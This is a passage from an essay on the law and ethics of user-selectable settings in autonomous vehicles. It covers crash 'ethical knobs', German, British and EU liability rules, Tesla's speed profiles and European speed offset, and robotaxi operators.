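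This is a practical advantage for anyone who wants to sell such cars, but it is odd that the same pedestrians could die in the same way and the legality of their deaths would depend on whether an engineer or a passenger had chosen the setting.

Necessity is also a doubtful defence for Steve. He turned the knob at home, when he was in no danger, and he could have picked a setting that would not kill the child. Contissa and colleagues answer that his life is directly at stake in the crash and that he had foreseen this when he chose. But they do not treat the timing consistently. They hold that a safe passenger who chose in advance loses the excuse a human driver would have, of merely letting people die, yet they let a passenger in danger keep a human driver's excuse of necessity, although choosing in advance weakens that too. One common understanding of necessity is that the law makes allowance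 for people whose will gives way under terrible pressure, and Steve was under no such pressure when he chose his setting.

Steve's lawyer could reply that the court should consider the moment when the car acts, since the setting harms nobody until then. That argument is reasonable if Steve is in the car. If he set the car to egoistic mode and lent it to a colleague, he was in no more danger than the programmer. German criminal law can excuse people who save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, so he might have a defence if the passenger was his daughter but not if it was the colleague.

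### Sacrificing a bystander to save more people

Santoni de Sio objects to programming cars to minimise deaths because, as Contissa and colleagues report his argument, the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. English courts made a narrow exception in 2000, when the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins although it knew the weaker twin would die. That case differs from that of a passer-by on the pavement because the weaker twin's body was killing her sister, both would have died within months without the operation, and judges heard the evidence beforehand.

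If Santoni de Sio is right, the impartial setting is legally problematic, as is the egoistic one. When several pedestrians are in the road and one passer-by is beside it, Contissa and colleagues want the car to swerve into the passer-by, whatever mode the user selected. On Santoni de Sio's reading, the law forbids this kind of killing.

Santoni de Sio turned to the law hoping to find an answer that people could accept despite their moral disagreements. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his answer does not achieve this. A utilitarian, for example, could say that rulings about shipwrecks and surgery are poor guides for engineers who write one policy for millions of cars.

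*Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* reaches a similar conclusion under German law. When engineers write a rule, the potential victims are not yet known, so the rule doesn't make any particular person less safe. Anyone might turn out to be the lone passer-by or one of the group. A rule that lowers everyone's risk was therefore in the interest of even the person it eventually kills when it was written. Seat belts are similar, because they can do harm in about 1% of accidents but save far more people than they hurt.

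In German law, a person intends a death if they recognise it as possible and accept it. Somebody who writes a rule for fatal crashes seems to do both, and the article acknowledges that this is a problem for programmers. It argues, however, that a programmer does not create a danger the law disapproves of if they reduce the risk people already face and have no option that spares everyone.

This defence suits an impartial setting much better than an egoistic one, which makes the passenger safer by putting other people in more danger. The article gives two reasons for favouring passengers. Human drivers already protect themselves instinctively, so society would lose nothing, and cars that didn't favour their passengers might not sell. But it also argues that passengers gain most from the technology and that it would be unfair for them to pass the remaining risk to people outside the car. If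 accepting a possible death counts as intention for a programmer, it presumably could for Steve too, and a German prosecutor might then treat his choice as worse than carelessness.

### How much selfishness would the law allow?

Even if the defence of necessity protects Steve, his choice must be proportionate to the danger he faces. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the defence would cover the knob's most selfish settings, and leave it to legislators or courts to set the limit.

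Courts are badly placed to set a limit on how far users may favour their own lives. When a human driver pleads necessity, the court judges one emergency after it has happened and need not put a number on anything, whereas an ethics setting needs a number beforehand. If legislators left the limit to the courts, the first users to kill someone would learn it at their own trials. A statutory maximum would be clearer, but a parliament would have to state openly how many times more a passenger may value their own life than a child's, and few politicians would want to defend any figure above one.

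Lin argues that a manufacturer is also liable if it offers an illegal setting, and Contissa and colleagues agree. This seems fair, because a company can find out what the law allows far more easily than its customers can. But this liability also gives the company a reason to leave out any setting close to the legal limit, so it would probably offer fewer settings than the law allows.

### German law

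Germany has gone further than most countries in regulating these choices. In 2017 an Ethics Commission appointed by the transport minister published rules for them. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) compares those rules with the law that followed. The Commission put human life above animals and property. It prohibited distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents, as well as offsetting victims against one another. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Another rule moves accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the decisions.

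Kirchmair points out that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation for the rule about victims. In their report, they suggest that a policy of minimising deaths could be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be hurt, but they decline to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

The 2021 Act on autonomous driving adopted only some of this. It requires a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority, and if every option threatens human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The Act contains no general ban on offsetting lives and no duty to save the greater number.

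A setting that favoured the young over the old would therefore be unlawful. Being a passenger is probably not a personal characteristic in this sense, but a 2022 decree deals with passengers separately. After a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, the government added a requirement that Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". When a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not prioritise the occupants over those people. This rules out egoistic mode and every knob position above 0.5.

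The wording arguably leaves room for a user who wants the car to put other people first. The Commission said that nobody should have a duty to sacrifice themselves, and a voluntary setting imposes no such duty. But the decree also requires the car to give the highest priority to the safety of everyone, including its occupants, so a manufacturer might struggle to get approval for a car that would deliberately kill its passenger. The accident-avoidance rules also give the user no part in the decision. Kirchmair supports this exclusion, arguing that legislators must settle these dilemmas because companies and private individuals may not make life-or-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are in danger.

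The child's parents would not have to prove anything about the setting to get compensation. German law generally makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries it causes, regardless of fault, and requires the keeper to have insurance. In practice this is close to what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose.

### British law

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. If a vehicle can travel without anyone on board who is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A person who is in a position to take control is the "user-in-charge" and generally has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must still take over when the car issues a valid request.

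The Act has no provision on ethics settings, so it neither guarantees nor forbids a personal one. A setting would still have to meet the Act's general standard. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car with its knob at 0.95 seems unlikely to meet that standard. A regulator would also have to be satisfied with every position a user could choose, so a narrow range around the impartial setting would have a better chance.

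The immunity is hard to reconcile with the idea that personal settings make users answerable. If Steve's car kills the child while driving itself, he could argue that the death resulted from the way the car drove, which is what the immunity covers. A prosecutor could argue that turning the knob was his own, separate act. Parliament granted the immunity because a person who is not driving should not answer for the driving, and that reason is weaker for someone who told the car whom to protect.

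Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The parents would not need to establish whether Steve or the manufacturer was responsible. The full 2024 scheme is not yet in operation, but in 2025 the government said it planned to complete it in the second half of 2027.

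### European product liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive expressly counts software as a product. People injured by a defective product, including pedestrians who never bought it, can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive does not govern what Steve himself owes, which depends on national law.

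A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive's introductory text, the first test depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on Steve's own preferences. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product. A manufacturer that supplies an egoistic mode would struggle to argue that it could not foresee users selecting it.

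The manufacturer also could not reduce its payment to the child's parents by blaming Steve. The directive does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability to a victim because someone else's conduct also contributed to the harm, or exclude that liability through a contract with the buyer. The outcome might differ if the car were in altruistic mode and killed Steve. His family would have to persuade a court that the car was defective even though it did what he had asked, and the court would probably want to know how clearly the manufacturer had explained the setting to him.

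The directive does not prohibit personal settings. But a manufacturer could have to compensate victims for harm caused by its customers' choices, which gives it a strong commercial reason to offer a narrow range of settings or none.

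## What can users set in vehicles on the road today?

No carmaker is known to sell a vehicle that lets its user weigh one person's life against another's. The nearest thing on the market is a choice of driving style. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of Tesla's owner's manual describes five speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, which control how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes. The system is driver assistance, because a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

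### Who bears the risk in ordinary driving

In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the ethics of self-driving cars should pay more attention to mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view of the pavement or turning across oncoming traffic. First, software needs specific instructions for these situations. A driving instructor can tell a learner to take care at crossings, but an engineer has to specify how fast the car approaches one. Second, a small difference in that speed matters a great deal once many cars repeat it every day. Himmelreich also thinks dilemmas like the tunnel seem to demand a moral answer when they need a political one, about how people who disagree can share the same roads.

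A modest setting, such as speed, can matter a great deal. Suppose a child steps out 9.5 metres in front of a car in a 30 km/h zone. The car starts to brake half a second later, then slows by 7 metres per second every second.

| Car's speed | Distance it needs to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | Stops just short of the child |
| 33 km/h (10% over the limit) | 10.6 m | Hits the child at 14 km/h |
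| 45 km/h (50% over the limit) | 17.4 m | Hits the child at 38 km/h |

Driving a kilometre at 33 km/h instead of 30 saves 11 seconds, and driving it at 45 saves 40 seconds. The people in the car benefit from the time saved, while the child bears nearly all the danger.

The risk is divided differently on a motorway. There are no pedestrians, and someone who speeds takes on a large share of the extra risk, along with people in nearby cars. Cutting the following distance from two seconds to one at 100 km/h brings the car 28 metres closer to the vehicle in front, which also endangers the people in both vehicles. A lane change can save the occupants time but leaves drivers in the next lane less room to react. A single control that makes a car more aggressive everywhere will therefore endanger its own passengers on some roads and mostly other people elsewhere.

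Users can understand a driving style better than a crash setting. Someone who picks a faster style will feel the difference in braking the same afternoon, whereas someone who picks "protect the passengers" will probably never see what it does. Choosing a driving style therefore partly meets Millar's standard of informed consent. It falls short because passengers cannot feel a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of killing a cyclist.

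### A dial for the passenger

In *No Wheel but a Dial* (2022), Himmelreich considered who should choose a car's settings. He concluded that the existing arguments for passenger control and for mandatory settings both fail, but he thought they still pointed to requirements that any good way of regulating the cars' driving should meet. He proposed a design for passenger settings that would meet these requirements and give passengers some say over how the car drives, even without a steering wheel.

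This kind of dial avoids several objections to the ethical knob. Nobody has to choose a victim in advance, so Lin's complaint about menus of victims has less force. The dial would also affect every journey, whereas most users of the knob would never find out whether it worked. And people reasonably disagree about how much time a little extra safety is worth. Under liberal neutrality, individuals would settle that sort of question for themselves.

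Pedestrians and cyclists would have no control over the dial. If a passenger turns it towards speed in a 30 km/h zone, a child who steps into the road faces a worse crash without having agreed to the risk. Gogoll and Müller's argument also applies, because each passenger gains a little by hurrying, but everyone on foot is worse off if all passengers hurry.

A driving-style setting is easiest to defend where the user bears the inconvenience, for example by arriving later, staying in the slow lane or braking more gently. For other choices, the range of options matters more than which one the user picks. If a regulator allowed only speeds and gaps that were acceptable to people outside the car, passengers could choose freely among them. A range that allowed speeds up to 50% over the limit would be much harder to justify, however carefully a passenger used it.

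### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Instead of offering a setting, carmakers could have the car copy its owner's driving style. Basu, Yang and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether people would like that in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). Participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than they thought. Their preferences varied with the traffic situation.

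This is a problem for systems that learn by imitation, and asking people what they want leads to the same mistake. An owner who asks for "my usual style" wants a car that drives more gently than they do. The problem also matters for Millar's account. If the car is to carry out Steve's wishes, it should drive the way he thinks he drives, leaving cyclists plenty of room.

The result is good for people outside the car, though partly by luck. Passengers may prefer defensive driving because sudden movements are unpleasant when someone else has control, and that preference wouldn't favour leaving more room where passengers wouldn't notice the difference. A simulator also removes people's reasons for hurrying, such as a meeting, so someone who enjoys a cautious car there may want a different one when they are running late.

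### Tesla's five profiles

According to Tesla's manual, the Sloth profile drives under the speed limit, and Chill keeps to slower lanes with few lane changes. Standard drives at "normal speed" and matches the flow of traffic. Hurry is faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still and changes lanes even more often. The car also takes into account posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. Sloth is the default, but when the driver selects another profile, the car keeps it for later trips.

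Earlier versions of the software let owners set a maximum speed. Tesla removed that setting in version 14, in 2025, and used the profiles to control both speed and driving style. It released Mad Max in mid-October of that year. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* describes a video of a Tesla enthusiast's car travelling at 84 mph in a 65 mph zone.

Within days, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying, "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". SlashGear reports that NHTSA opened a separate investigation the same month into more than 50 incidents in which Teslas using the system had crashed or broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights.

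Many owners disliked losing the maximum speed setting. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, reported in August that the profiles change between software updates, sometimes greatly. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. Owners often took over driving because of the system's speed. They thought a profile should control driving style and let the driver, who pays any fine, set the speed.

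Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the company had no plans to bring the setting back. He called it an "anti-pattern", a software engineer's term for a common solution that tends to make things worse. He also repeated that Tesla was trying to fit the system more closely to drivers' personal preferences. These positions are compatible if Tesla expects its software to learn how fast each owner likes to go and sees a manual limit as a crude substitute.

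But learning from owners has a built-in bias towards drivers. Suppose the software treats every driver takeover as a sign that it did something wrong. Drivers can then correct a car they find too slow or too fast by accelerating or braking, but a cyclist whom the car passes too closely has no way to give the software feedback. Unless the driver notices and takes over on the cyclist's behalf, the software will count that pass as a success.

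### Europe and the speed offset

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* classes it as driver assistance that works under the driver's supervision. The five profiles are not available in Europe. According to Reuters' *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, European cars instead have a function that adapts to the flow of traffic and a "Speed Offset" that lets drivers choose how far the car may exceed the limit. The version RDW approved allowed an offset of up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

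On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the committee that would decide on EU-wide approval. It recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the offset, because letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, made a similar complaint in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*. It added that there was no public evidence for RDW's claim that the system improves road safety when drivers use it correctly.

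Tesla's defenders reasonably reply that drivers already have this power. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* points out that drivers can also set ordinary cruise control above the limit. Officials in Denmark and Estonia said that drivers remain responsible when they use the system, and Estonia approved it for that reason despite its worries about speeding.

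The Danish and Estonian officials were judging one driver's decision, and the offset adds little to what a driver can already do with the accelerator. The Swedish letter was about the effects of many cars speeding by design. Thoma's distinction between low-level and high-level agents fits this disagreement well, although nobody involved mentioned dilemmas or trolley problems. The Swedish argument seems stronger for cities. Drivers usually use cruise control on open roads, and they still have to steer. Tesla's system also works on residential streets, and because it leaves drivers less to do, they may be slower to notice that the car is going too fast for the children nearby.

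In September a Belgian road-safety group published tests of the system around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* that the car broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested and tried to pass cyclists where the law forbids it. The attempts to pass cyclists reveal more about whose choices the car carries out. A driver can set a speed offset, but neither of the European speed controls sets a rule for overtaking cyclists, so the software determined that behaviour and the driver could only step in to stop it.

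The German transport ministry said in October that Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading, because the driver must pay attention throughout and stays fully responsible. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that in the resulting agreement Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and capped its speed at 10% over the limit, and Germany agreed to support its approval. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers.

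France, previously one of the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level. The member states are due to vote on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). A rejection would also cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

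The 10% limit is the kind of compromise that supporters of restricted menus have in mind, because drivers keep a choice but regulators remove the worst options. In the example of the child, it cuts the impact speed from 38 km/h to 14 km/h, but a car that kept to the speed limit would not have hit the child. It is odd for governments to approve a setting whose only function is to break a law they enforce against everyone else. Perhaps they accept it because a car that holds exactly to the speed limit in faster traffic can be a nuisance or even a hazard. That is a reasonable argument for allowing the setting on motorways, but a poor one for allowing it on streets with a 30 km/h limit.

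### Whose proxy is a Tesla?

The manual for a supervised Tesla states that the owner is driving "at all times", so on paper the car is nobody's moral proxy. In practice, the car makes many decisions by itself, subject to the driver's veto. For example, it changes lanes without the driver's confirmation, and the driver has to cancel any change they don't want. There is enough time to do this during a slow lane change on an empty motorway. Beside a cyclist, the veto can come too late, because the car may already be alongside by the time the driver sees that the gap is too small.

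Millar would ask who chose the settings, and updates complicate the answer. Suppose Steve selects Standard in March because it keeps close to the limit on the road past his daughter's school, and in April an update makes Standard 10% faster. Steve didn't choose the faster driving, so until he notices and chooses again, the car is Tesla's proxy on that road. It is as if the maker of Jane's defibrillator had changed the conditions for giving a shock without moving the switch.

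Even without updates, Steve's choice would fall short of Millar's standard of informed consent. He can learn from the manual that Mad Max is quicker than Hurry, but not how fast either will go past the school. He also can't combine the speed of Chill with the lane changes of Standard, or ask for more room around cyclists at any speed. But unlike Jane, he can change his mind immediately, by rolling a button on the steering wheel or pressing the brake.

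Thoma asks for whom the car *should* act, and the fact that Tesla wrote the profiles doesn't answer that. Her distinction between responsibility and framing is still useful, because the Tesla case reverses her example. She imagined designers who try to choose as users would but keep the responsibility themselves. Tesla keeps most of the control, while regulators and the manual leave the responsibility with the driver. Thoma holds that anyone who will be responsible for a decision has some claim to have it framed from their own position. If she is right, Steve has a stronger claim to control his car's speed than Tesla's arrangement allows.

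That claim partly supports the owners who want their maximum speed setting back. A ceiling at or below the speed limit makes Steve's car safer for the people around it, though it slows him down and sometimes annoys the driver behind. An offset above the limit saves him time but puts other people at greater risk. Being responsible for fines doesn't entitle him to the offset, since paying a fine does nothing for the child. Tesla and its European regulators have ended up with roughly the opposite of what this suggests, because American owners cannot set a ceiling and European owners can set an offset.

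Elluswamy's plan to fit the system to personal preferences would make the car look more like its driver's proxy, but whether it would be one depends on how the software learns. The choice would still be Steve's if he could see and correct what the software had learned about him. But if it inferred from years of his driving, without his knowledge, that he likes to go 10% over the limit, he would be held responsible for a habit he never approved and, on the evidence from Basu, Yang and colleagues, probably doesn't know he has.

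### Who is the user of a robotaxi?

A robotaxi has no supervising driver, and its passenger usually doesn't own it. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), these cars lack the usual steering wheel, brake pedal and accelerator. The same day, the agency opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards.

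In 2025, passengers in Waymo's robotaxis could choose the music, set the temperature, change the destination and tell the car to pull over. They could not make it drive faster or leave more room for cyclists. Pulling over was the only one of these controls that helped a passenger who thought the car was driving badly, and it ended the ride.

The company that runs the fleet therefore decides how the cars drive, and it is answerable for the results in a way that Tesla is not when a person is driving. In October 2026, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) recorded a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools while children are arriving or leaving. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the record lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, nobody can claim that a human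 driver was fully responsible.

People who argue for user choice assume that it's obvious who the user is. In a privately owned car, the same person usually buys it, rides in it and picks the settings. A robotaxi separates these roles. Suppose Steve buys a driverless car and lets a company hire it out while he is at work. When Maria takes it to the airport, Steve owns the car, the company runs it, and Maria rides in it.

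Millar argued for consulting Steve in the tunnel because Steve's life was at risk. In the taxi, that reason applies to Maria, and owning the car doesn't entitle Steve to decide for her. But Maria is on board for half an hour, may never use the car again, and may be in a hurry. She has little reason to care how her setting affects the neighbourhoods on the way, or to learn what it means before she confirms it. Some riders will be drunk, or will be children travelling alone.

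By Thoma's definition, the low-level agent in an ordinary taxi is the driver, not the passenger, because the driver makes the driving decisions. A robotaxi replaces the driver, and nobody in the car makes those decisions any more. Passengers never had authority over how close a taxi came to a cyclist, so a fleet operator that decides this takes no choice away from Maria. The case for user choice is therefore weaker in a robotaxi than in a car she would otherwise have driven herself.

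The operator is a high-level agent that can see the total effect of a setting across thousands of trips, so it is better informed than Maria, but it is not impartial. If 1,000 robotaxis each give 30 rides a day and a faster driving style saves a minute per ride, each car gains half an hour, enough time for at least one more fare. The company would sell at least 1,000 extra rides a day, and pedestrians would bear much of the added risk. But the company could also lose its operating permit after a serious crash, which gives it a reason to choose a more cautious style. Its choice would depend more on its finances and its regulator than on what its passengers want.

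Taxi passengers have always had a small say in how they are driven. A decent driver will go gently for someone with a bad back or a sleeping baby, but may refuse to speed up for someone who is late. A robotaxi could follow the same custom by letting Maria choose a style gentler than the operator's normal one, but not a more aggressive one. When strangers shared a car, it could follow the most cautious request. The setting would be modest, but everyone would have some use for it, and Maria could make the ride as gentle as she liked without putting people outside the car at greater risk, provided the car wasn't so slow that it got in their way.
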